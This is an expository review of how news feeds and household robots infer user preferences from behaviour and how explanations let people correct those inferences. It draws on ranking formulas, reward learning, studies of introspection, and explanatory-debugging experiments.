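# Explanations as a means of correcting learned preferences in news feeds and home robots

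## How feeds and robots infer preferences, and how a person can correct them

Recommender systems, the programs that choose posts for a news feed or products for a shop's front page, have to infer what a person wants from what the person does. So do robots that learn household tasks from people. A feed relies mainly on implicit feedback, meaning actions such as watching, clicking or skipping that the software counts as signs of preference. A robot often relies on demonstrations, in which a person performs the task as an example. These inferred preferences can be wrong. Researchers working on explanation and user control study whether people can correct the errors once the system shows them what it has inferred.

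If someone opens a kitchen renovation video on Instagram, then puts the phone down to answer the door while it plays to the end, the record of that visit looks the same as a keen viewer's. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, the company's public account of the page where Instagram suggests new posts, lists the predictions behind those suggestions. They include the chance that a user will watch more than 95 per cent of a video and the chance that the user will follow its author. Time already spent on that author's posts is an input to both, so the unattended video may well lead to more renovation videos.

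*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, describes a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. Because it is hard to control everything at once, the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Later, the robot always keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop, because the demonstrations did not convey that the person cared about the laptop too.

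### From actions to a ranked feed

Explore chooses from billions of posts, too many for its most accurate model to process each time someone opens the page, so the software narrows them down in stages. Retrieval collects up to 1,500 candidates, a fast early ranking cuts these to 100, and a slower model puts the 100 in order.

Retrieval works largely by similarity. Meta (2023) explained in an engineering post that one neural network turns data about the user into a list of numbers (an embedding) and a second network does the same for each post. Training brings the two embeddings close together when the user is likely to engage with the post, so the posts with embeddings nearest the user's become candidates. Another retrieval method skips the user's embedding and looks for posts similar to ones the user has liked, saved or shared. Meta's engineers warn that starting this method from a randomly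 clicked item can flood a person's recommendations with irrelevant material, much as happens to the owner of the unattended phone.

The slower model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a candidate, and a formula combines the predictions:

Value = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less) + …

Here P is a predicted probability and w is the weight of the action. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for a click, 4 for a like and 10 for a request to see less. A renovation video with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 for these actions scores 0.30. A cookery clip with 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01 scores 0.22 and ranks below it. If the user taps "Not interested" on a few renovation videos and the predicted probability of a request to see less doubles to 0.04, the renovation video's score drops to 0.10 and it ranks below the cookery clip.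 A last step applies rules to the ranked list, for instance to keep posts by one author from appearing in a row.

Meta's engineers tune the weights to trade one measure of engagement off against another. A user's behaviour affects the predicted probabilities, but a user who wants likes to count for less in general has no button for that. X describes a similar design for its For You feed, in which a single large neural network predicts engagements and a weighted combination of those predictions gives the final score. X released the feed's code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

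### From demonstrations to feature weights

A robot's preference model has much the same shape, except that the terms are aspects of the task instead of predicted clicks. Roboticists usually call it a reward function:

score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

Each f measures one feature of a possible movement x, and each w is that feature's weight. In the coffee task, Merker and her co-authors used four features: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup is. If the weight on laptop distance is zero, a path over the keyboard scores the same as a path around it when the other three features are equal.

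To get from behaviour to weights, the robot needs some assumption about how people choose. The standard one is that people tend to pick the option with the higher score but do not always manage it. For two options A and B, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [score(A) − score(B)]))

This is the logistic formula. When the scores are equal, it gives a 50 per cent chance that the person chooses A. β measures how reliably the person's choices follow the scores. When A is better by one point, the chance is 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of human input fit the same model once the robot has a suitable set of options to compare. A demonstration counts as a choice of one path out of all those the person could have shown. Switching the robot off also counts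 as a choice, because the person could have left it running.

To learn the weights, the program works backwards through the formula. It either searches for the weights that would have made the observed demonstrations most probable, or keeps a range of candidate weights and updates its confidence in each with every new example. Every demonstration kept the cup upright, so uprightness gets a large weight. The distances from the laptop were scattered, so that weight comes out near zero. It would also come out near zero for somebody who did not mind the distance, so the actions alone cannot show whether this person minds.

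One practical advantage of robots of this type over feeds is that their features have names a person can recognise, such as "distance to the laptop". Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes point out in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* that the numbers in a recommender's embeddings have no obvious meaning, which makes it hard to tell users exactly how the system arrived at a recommendation, let alone allow them to change it. A feed therefore needs an extra layer of translation to show users anything readable.

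### What a system can show

The field uses "explanation" broadly to mean anything a system displays about why it acted, what it has inferred or what it is unsure of. The most familiar kind gives the reason for a single item or action. For example, Amazon labels some products with the earlier purchase that led it to recommend them. A shop might tell a customer that it recommends a phone because the customer asked for light models.

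A standing profile is broader, since it lists what the system has inferred about the person in general. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name now running on Instagram and Facebook. A language model writes a user's interests as short phrases, and the software checks each phrase against the user's history before displaying it. Users see a ranked subset of a larger list, and Guo and colleagues are careful not to claim that the profile exposes everything the recommender has learned.

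A system can also state its uncertainty. In the experiments by Merker and colleagues, the robot looks for features whose values vary widely across the demonstrations and says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop. This tells the person where more information would help, without making any claim about what they want.

What the display shows may not come from the calculation that produced the behaviour. Jannach and colleagues describe methods that construct a plausible reason separately and attach it to a recommendation that a different model made. Such a method might, for instance, find that customers who bought one product often bought another. The reason may satisfy a curious shopper, but it can mislead someone trying to correct the system, because objecting to it may not affect whatever caused the recommendation.

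### Ways of correcting

The quickest correction is a thumbs up or down, or Instagram's "Not interested" option on a post, but it carries little information. A negative response doesn't show whether the user objected to the subject, the author, or seeing the same joke four times that week. In the model by Jeon and colleagues, a negative signal means that the person would have preferred the behaviour they expected, and the robot still has to infer what that was.

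Editing a profile is more specific. A CLEAR user can suppress "Reality TV" and add "Painting", and Instagram also lets people name topics they want more or less of. Amazon has a narrower control that lets customers stop it from using a particular purchase for recommendations. This helps when the purchase was a gift and Amazon wrongly inferred the buyer's taste from it.

With free text or speech, people can give instructions that the designers never put in a menu, but the software first has to connect the words to behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice of the set of paths that comply with it. The robot can then compare the average score of that set with the averages of the sets for other things the person could have said. A sentence that fits many different paths narrows the range of plausible weights only a little.

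A new demonstration shows all of the behaviour the person wants, and is most useful when the person knows what to emphasise. Merker and colleagues ask for extra demonstrations after the robot has named the doubtful feature. Their method then uses the extra demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

People can also push the robot's arm. Most controllers yield to the push and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot works out how the push changes the features of its path, adjusts the feature weights accordingly, and replans the rest of the movement. Because the weights have changed, the correction can carry over to other places. A robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer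 to a second one.

### The correction loop

Nunes and Jannach reviewed more than 200 papers on explanations and found only seven that concentrated on letting the user tell the system it is wrong. In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues argue for joining explanation to correction because people who understand a model can then give it feedback. A series of steps has to succeed for that feedback to improve the model's behaviour.

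1. The system infers a preference from actions. This goes wrong when the action had some other cause, as with a gift or an unattended phone, or when the person's taste has since changed.

2. The system shows the inference. Many show nothing. Others display a reason that did not drive the behaviour, or a partial profile that happens to leave out the mistaken entry.

3. The person notices the error. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, found that Facebook users often put missing stories down to their friends' decisions to exclude them, when the feed's software had done the filtering. Nobody corrects an inference they do not know exists. Even people who know may never find the display: in a survey about Amazon's explanations that Jannach and colleagues report, over 90 per cent of participants knew they could influence their recommendations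 somehow, about 20 per cent knew of the page for doing so, and about 8 per cent had used it.

4. The person gives an instruction. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) objects that most controls assume a user who already knows what to adjust, whereas people often sense only that something is off. Physical corrections have a clumsier version of the problem. Somebody who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a cup nearer the table may tilt the cup without meaning to.

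5. The system updates its preference model. An update can capture too much, as when the robot learns from the accidental tilt as well as the intended lowering. It can also fail to last. A feed that recomputes its profile from old behaviour may restore the interest that a user has just deleted, and Guo and colleagues prevent this by storing edits separately and giving them precedence over later inferences.

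6. The system behaves differently. In a feed the correction has to reach retrieval as well as ranking. If none of the 1,500 candidates is about painting, no reordering will put painting in front of the user.

Losey and colleagues tested a remedy for the accidental tilt. Twelve people corrected a cup-carrying robot by pushing it. One version of the software updated every feature weight after a push, and the other updated only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. The selective version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and it learned better overall when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. But when only the height needed correcting, it ended up further from the right height than the other version. The selective rule is a guess about what the person meant, so it can discard part of a correct instruction.

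### Understanding, feeling in control and better behaviour

Studies of explanation and correction measure whether people understand the system better, whether they feel more in control of it, and whether it behaves more as they wish. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but any of them can change without the others.

The feeling of control is the easiest effect to produce. *The Illusion of Control* combined an interview study with an online study of a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the results disappointed them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) likewise lists trust and the feeling of control among the things an illusory feed control can raise.

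A questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) asked people to compare the recommenders they already used with a prototype that explained its choices and offered feed settings. Average ratings of transparency rose from 2.95 to 4.63, and ratings of control from 2.77 to 4.51. These differences are large, but they measure how users perceived the interface, not whether their recommendations improved.

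Understanding does not guarantee the other outcomes either. When Eslami and colleagues followed up with their participants two to six months later, knowing about the algorithm had strengthened feelings of control over the site, but most participants were about as satisfied as before. Explanations can also mislead people. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues warn in *No Explainability without Accountability* that explanations can promote over-reliance on a model or undermine trust in it.

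A robot's behaviour can also improve without becoming easier to predict. In another experiment by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected a robot that began each task with the wrong objective. They used less force, spent less time intervening and got movements closer to the target path when the robot learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.10 for understanding what they wanted and the other 1.70, but they did not find the learning robot's reactions any more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

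The experimenters could measure the improvement because they had chosen the target path and shown it to the participants beforehand. A feed has no such target, so Guo and colleagues measure, among other things, the share of a user's newly declared interests for which at least one matching video appears later the same day. This shows whether an edit affected the recommendations, but the user may still dislike the videos.

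## Theory: why actions leave preferences ambiguous and what a stated correction adds

A video that plays while the user answers the door misleads a feed because the user wasn't choosing to watch it. Real choices can also mislead a feed. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns from what its owner eats and stocks the kitchen to match. The owner has no self-control around Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry reliably keeps milk in stock and occasionally orders something new that he likes. But the Doritos always disappear, so it starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. It predicts accurately what the owner will eat, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

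### The inversion problem

The pantry learned what its owner eats instead of what he wants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state that is not in the data, so the software has to work backwards from behaviour to infer it. They define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose deliberately, and they accept that nobody can measure this exactly.

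They compare the task to sonar. Sonar gives a submarine commander only the time each sound takes to come back. Turning those times into distances requires the physics of sound in water, including the effects of temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of how wants turn into actions. This is easier to forget with clicks because a click already looks like a preference.

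Habit, fatigue and circumstances, as well as impulse, can make people's actions differ from what they want. People do a great deal out of habit, usually with good results. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and software trained on their diagnoses learns those errors too. People also tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking users' eyes, and search engineers could then allow for it in their rankings, so preferences can sometimes be inferred from actions.

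*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that people often adapt their behaviour to their best guess about how a system works. A user who has learned that clicking on one celebrity story brings twenty more may skip a celebrity story they want to read.

Collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem. Ten years of records would help the pantry predict the owner's snacking better, but they would still contain nothing about what he wishes he ate.

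Kleinberg and Mullainathan find a real case in an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The gap remained after the auditors allowed for how much users said they wanted to see each post, and when asked, users seemed to value posts from both groups equally. The proposed explanation is that people scroll quickly, that quick reactions favour one's own group, and that the feed learned from those reactions. A settled bias that users hid from researchers would not easily explain two other results. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

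Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not uniquely determine a goal and a way of pursuing it. The pantry's owner may want Doritos and act sensibly, or want to avoid them but have a weak will. In principle, he could even loathe them and always do the opposite of what he wants. All of these accounts fit the empty bags. Choosing the simplest account does not reliably identify the true one, and watching him in more situations does not help. Telling them apart requires an assumption about people that comes from outside the data.

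A correction is also behaviour. When the owner tells the pantry to stop buying Doritos, the instruction helps only if the designer assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their wants. That assumption is easier to accept than the pantry's original one, that people want whatever they eat, but it still needs a defence.

### Which feature drove the choice

Even a deliberate choice is ambiguous, because the options usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge, so it treats every recorded difference as an equally plausible cause.

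In one set of experiments, each participant made 20 choices, and the software described every option with 4,096 numbers. A vast range of weightings of those numbers can fit all 20 choices perfectly but predict different next choices. The method used in the experiments therefore reduces the numbers to a few named dimensions that a person can read and edit.

A feed has an extra difficulty because users can react only to what it shows them. If most of the funny films it recommends are also violent, users' viewing histories will contain little evidence of whether they like humor, violence or both.

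### Indifference or inattention

In the coffee example, the demonstrations left the robot unable to tell whether the person cared about the laptop. Merker and colleagues explain why with a small change to the usual choice formula. Instead of a single β for how reliably people follow their preferences, each feature gets its own:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, f is a feature's value and w is its weight. Each β now measures how consistently the person attends to that feature while demonstrating.

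Attention and weight appear only as a product, so a weight of 4 with an attention level of 0.25 produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 1 with an attention level of 1. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the laptop at all (w = 0), or may care a great deal but have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it (β = 0). Twenty more demonstrations under the same conditions would leave the same ambiguity.

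The difference matters once the robot takes over the task. The robot can easily track four features at once, so it needs to know the weight the person gives each feature, separate from how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. When the robot asks about the laptop by name, as it does in the study, the person pays more attention to the laptop but presumably gives it the same weight. The robot can then use new demonstrations to tell the two apart.

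Skipped posts on a feed are similarly ambiguous. Someone who scrolls past a friend's exhibition announcement may be uninterested or may not have noticed it.

### How much one correction is worth

An invented example shows what a correction can add. A film recommender scores films on humour and violence. A user picks a film that is one point funnier and one point more violent than the film he rejects. The program assigns a probability of one third to each of three pairs of weights for humour and violence: (2, 0) for someone who cares only about humour, (0, 2) for someone who cares only about violence, and (1, 1) for someone who likes both.

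The chosen film scores two points more than the rejected one under all three pairs. With β = 1, the logistic formula therefore gives the user's choice a probability of 0.88. Because this probability is the same for all three pairs, each pair's own probability stays at one third, even after a hundred more choices of the same kind.

The program now shows the user its inferences, "likes funny films" and "likes violence", and he strikes out the second. Suppose a person with weights (2, 0) would do this with probability 0.9, a person with (0, 2) with probability 0.1, and a person with (1, 1) with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the old probability of each pair of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would strike out that line, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

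| Weights (humour, violence) | Probability of the original choice | Probability of striking out "likes violence" | Probability of these weights after the edit | Chance of preferring a funny, quiet film to a violent, unfunny one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The last column concerns a new pair of films in which the two features do not occur together. Before the edit, the program gave the user a 0.50 probability of choosing the funny, quiet film, which is the average of that column. After the edit, the probability is 0.69 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.12 + 0.23 × 0.50, or about 0.73.

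The program could have offered him the new pair instead of showing him its inferences. If he had chosen the funny, quiet film, its prediction for the next pair of that kind would have risen to about 0.69, and a second such choice would have raised it to 0.78. In this example, the edit helps more than one well-chosen comparison but less than two. It has a large advantage only when informative choices are scarce, because the person is new to the system or because the features keep appearing together. Wojtowicz and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where feedback helped most after a handful of choices and the models with and without feedback converged as choices accumulated.

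Leaving the line in place is also informative if the user has read it. The three probabilities are then 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, and the prediction for the funny, quiet film falls from 0.50 to 0.32. If he never opened the page, his silence is not evidence of agreement, and a program that treated it as such would start recommending violent films for no reason.

The probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 are made up, and a real system would have to estimate them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, have a formula for a closely related kind of answer. Their program shows someone two ways of driving a car, asks which is better, and then asks which feature was most responsible for the preference:

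P(person names feature i) = exp(β × wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × wⱼ × dⱼ)

Here d is how much the two options differ on a feature. People are most likely to name a feature that they care about and on which the options differ a lot, but they sometimes name another. The program updates its weights by Bayes' rule, as the film recommender does, and then picks the question whose answer would, on average, rule out the most remaining weightings.

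If the film user names humour as his reason, this formula with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50 under the three pairs of weights. These are the same probabilities as for the well-chosen comparison, so the answer also raises the prediction to 0.69. With β = 2, which assumes that people report their reasons more reliably, the prediction rises to 0.74. How much a correction improves the prediction therefore depends on how well people know why they chose.

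### Whether people know their own reasons

Many psychologists think people mostly do not know what drives their choices. Nisbett and Wilson argued this in an influential paper, adding that people construct their explanations afterwards. If so, the three strike-out probabilities in the film example would be closer together. If they were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the edit would raise the prediction only to 0.55. If they were equal, the edit would not change the prediction, and a program that still assumed 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 would be learning from noise.

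Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this directly in five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, then rated how much each attribute had counted. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes or plot and dialogue for films. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from the choices and compared it with the person's rating.

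The average correlation between the weights people reported and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and could earn money for accuracy, judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people have some direct access to their reasons and do not simply infer them from what they did.

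The sweeping version of the objection looks wrong, at least for choices like these. But the participants could see the attributes, which a person browsing thumbnails cannot, and they reported their reasons soon after choosing. The correlation was also lowest for films, the case closest to a feed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Moral Change or Noise?* that even people who chose very consistently tended to list more factors than they seemed to use.

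A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports contrary evidence. After 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants ranked as most important the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random guessing. However, 27 choices are few for estimating the weights of nine attributes, so errors in the estimates may explain part of the mismatch.

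A designer can allow for imperfect self-knowledge by giving a correction less influence where people report their reasons poorly. Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". Their program treats this answer as likely when all the features contributed about equally, so it avoids questions likely to produce it.

Some corrections do not depend on this kind of self-knowledge. "No more violent films" is an instruction about the future, and a user can mean it without knowing why he picked a violent one last night. The objection is strongest when a system asks people to confirm a reason for something they have already done.

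### Asking for one thing and choosing another

Suppose the user who struck out "likes violence" then picks a violent, unfunny film over a funny, quiet one. If the program treats the edit as ordinary evidence, this choice lowers its prediction from 0.73 to 0.52. A second such choice lowers it to 0.35, below its value before the edit. The editable profiles of CLEAR instead keep the edit despite such choices.

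Neither rule is neutral. The long economic tradition of revealed preference treats people's choices as the best guide to what they want. That view has some merit here, because people can state a wish without acting on it, and the wish may flatter them. Many people would add documentaries to a profile and never finish one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan favor people's deliberate preferences, and for the Doritos this seems right, because the owner had already decided how far to indulge his appetite and the pantry upset that arrangement.

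But people can also be wrong about their own interests when they state them deliberately. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually wanted a more defensive one. Copying their driving would have been a mistake too. People sometimes have to see an option before their statements or habits are a useful guide to what they want.

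The best defense of corrections is that predicting what a user will do doesn't settle what the feed should show him. A feed can correctly predict that a user will click on a gossip story and still leave it out because he asked not to see gossip. His later clicks on gossip show that he is still tempted, and that temptation was probably why he asked.

A system can also look for conflicts within a user's behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing fairly automatic actions, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end or writing a comment. Where the two diverge, clicks are a poor guide to what the user wants. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they want and applying the lessons to similar people and posts. This reduces the number of people who must be asked, but survey answers are themselves stated wishes, so it doesn't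 settle whether what people say they want should override their behaviour.

Data cannot settle which of a person's conflicting wants a system should serve. Letting the person decide, and easily change the decision, is a reasonable practical rule. Designers must still choose what the system does when someone deletes an interest but keeps spending time on it.

### Preferences that change, or form along the way

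The film example also assumed that the weights stay fixed while the program learns them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect research from psychology, economics and sociology that contradicts this. People hold several layers of preference at once, from passing urges to lasting values. These preferences change with age, hunger and the people they are with, and are partly formed by the interactions meant to reveal them. In their example, a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

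Asking people about their preferences can also shape those preferences. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Answers also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. After a difficult choice, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

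Keswani and colleagues measured how much people's choices shift over several days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life years gained from the transplant. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the side each patient appeared on shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

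On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the features favoured different patients than when nearly every feature favoured the same one. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

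These shifts made people's choices harder to predict. The researchers divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. For the 153 people who were less stable on both, a neural network trained on the person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were more stable on both. For the less stable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse on later ones.

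The shifts are harder to interpret. The people with steadier answers relied more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they really thought. A designer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not distinguish them, even over several sessions. They call for methods that also collect people's reasons. Kidney allocation is very different from choosing a video, and the participants were not doctors, so the percentages may not apply to a feed, but the difficulty of telling a change of mind from a lapse of attention very likely does.

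People can use a correction to tell the system that their preferences have changed. If someone deletes "kitchen renovation" and adds that the kitchen is finished, the system can update without waiting for weeks of skipped videos. The correction can hold until the person revises it, which suits changing preferences better than an average over years of clicks.

The objection is harder to answer when the system has helped to create the preference. A person with no settled view may accept a profile line such as "loves true crime" because it sounds plausible. If the feed then shows her true crime every evening for a month, she may well come to love it. The line would then be accurate and the model would predict her choices better, but neither fact would show that the original inference was right or that she would have wanted the feed to change her taste.

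## Laboratory experiments on correcting a model after seeing its reasons

Laboratory experimenters can show participants an explanation and ask what is wrong with it, so participants don't have to find a settings page or suspect an error first. These experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether people would notice a wrong inference on their own. They are better evidence on the later steps of the correction loop, namely whether people can give a useful instruction and whether the model predicts better after using that instruction.

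Todd Kulesza, Simone Stumpf, Margaret Burnett and colleagues, at Oregon State University and City University London, did much of the early work on correcting a model after seeing its reasons, which they called debugging. A program that adapts to one person has no specification apart from what that person wants, so only the user can tell when it has gone wrong.

### Lessons in how a radio station picks songs

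Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio service called AuPair to use as they liked over five days. A listener started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists from a library of about 36,000 songs. Listeners could correct a station by, for example, rating a song, saying that it was too mellow, telling the station to prefer garage rock, or banning everything from the 1980s.

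Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how the recommender worked, including where its descriptions of artists came from and how it used them to judge which artists were similar. Someone who understood this would know, for example, that a rare word such as "Merseybeat" steers the station better than a common one such as "oldies".

People who had the extra lesson scored higher on questions about how to get a given result from the station, on both the first and fifth days. The others did not learn much from using the station for five days, although they grew more confident that they understood it. The two groups did not differ reliably in their satisfaction with the playlists, and people who understood the recommender better at the end were not reliably more satisfied.

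Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much each person's understanding improved during the five days. Those who improved more tended to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. This relationship was weak, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the relationship between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The experiment also did not control how much each person improved, so a listener whose station was already going well may have experimented more and learned more as a result.

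The lesson may have made people more confident about using unfamiliar software. Of the 30 who received it, 22 ended the study more confident, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not. Confidence could matter for corrections, since people who fear making a system worse may not try to correct it.

A researcher explained AuPair's choices beforehand from a script, rather than AuPair explaining them itself. The only evidence that the music improved was what listeners said about it. Some listeners were also disappointed because the library did not have the artists they wanted, which no correction could fix.

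### Simplified and incomplete explanations

The next experiment used printed sheets instead of a teacher. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) played 17 people up to eight songs each and asked after every song why they thought the computer had chosen it. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes on the music site Last.fm and used their favourites to pick artists. It then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on features such as tempo and loudness.

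The sheets varied in soundness, meaning how truthfully each part of the explanation described the recommender, and completeness, meaning how much of the recommender the explanation covered. The soundest sheets showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least sound falsely attributed the recommendation to a single feature. The most complete sheets added a diagram of the whole process and listed all 15 similar listeners instead of five.

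Participants whose explanation sheets were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores for understanding. Those with sound but incomplete sheets scored among the worst. They studied the decision trees closely but still had little idea how the system had picked the artists. Those with complete but oversimplified sheets understood the artist selection best, but they included the three participants who trusted their explanations least. One of them could not see why the sheet kept mentioning loudness but never energy.

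With four or five people in each group, these differences are suggestive at best. Participants also could not correct the recommender, so the study tested only the display and people's understanding of it. The study is still directly relevant to correction because every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though all of them had a full list of the features it used. In a system that accepted corrections, a person with this belief could spend a long time giving feedback about singers that the system could not use.

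### Correcting a classifier word by word

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which the software explains its predictions and the user corrects it by changing the explanation.

Their principles for the explanation, which follow from the earlier studies, are that it should be sound and as complete as possible without overwhelming the reader. Four more principles concern corrections. Corrections should be actionable, which here means that people can make them by editing the explanation itself instead of using a separate control. People should be able to undo them. The software should always apply them, because people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect. It should also show the small changes that follow each edit, so that people can see whether their edits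 are helping.

These principles require a model simple enough to explain honestly and fast enough to update at once. The team chose naive Bayes, an old method of sorting text that treats each word as separate evidence. Their program, EluciDebug, looked like an email application and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It began with ten words and displayed each as a pair of bars, one for each folder. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change how strongly a word counted.

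The classifier estimates how typical a word is of a folder with this formula:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is the number of times the word appears in messages already in the folder, and p is an imaginary extra count, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero for a word the folder has never contained. Dragging a bar upwards raises p.

In an invented example, the ten words appear 40 times in the hockey messages, and two of those are "ice". The probability of "ice" in a hockey message is then (1 + 2) / (10 + 40), or 0.06. The baseball messages also contain 40 of the ten words but never "ice", which gives 0.02, so the word "ice" triples the odds that a message is about hockey rather than baseball. If the user drags the hockey bar to raise p from 1 to 11, the hockey probability becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 40), or about 0.22, which makes "ice" about eleven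 times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message.

A count of 11 would have less influence as more real messages were added to the folder. EluciDebug therefore raises p as the real counts grow, so that an edit keeps its influence.

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, which they could teach only by moving messages into the right folder. Each classifier started with five sorted messages per folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as they could.

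People with the full program added about 35 words each, removed 8 and adjusted others 18 times. They sorted 47 messages on average, while the comparison group sorted 182. Their classifiers ended with an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the comparison group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a classifier puts the wrong messages in a folder or misses the right ones. Each action with the full program also improved the score about twice as much as an action in the comparison group.

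The editing group's lead depended on keeping the word list short. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained all the classifiers on every word in the messages that people had sorted. The comparison group then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because it had sorted almost four times as many messages. The retraining ignored the word edits, yet the editing group's 0.87 was still slightly higher than the 0.85 it had achieved with the edits and the short list. The designers had limited the model to a few words so that people could read it, and that limit seems to have lowered accuracy by about as much as the editing raised it.

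Telling hockey from baseball takes only a few seconds, though, and there were more than a thousand messages to practise on. The paper's motivating example is an engineer who wants separate folders for a project, a sports pool and a colleague, but doesn't yet have enough email to train a classifier for any of them. With so few examples, naming the important words is likely to be a better use of her time. The results fit this, since the comparison group's classifiers were never ahead after the same number of actions.

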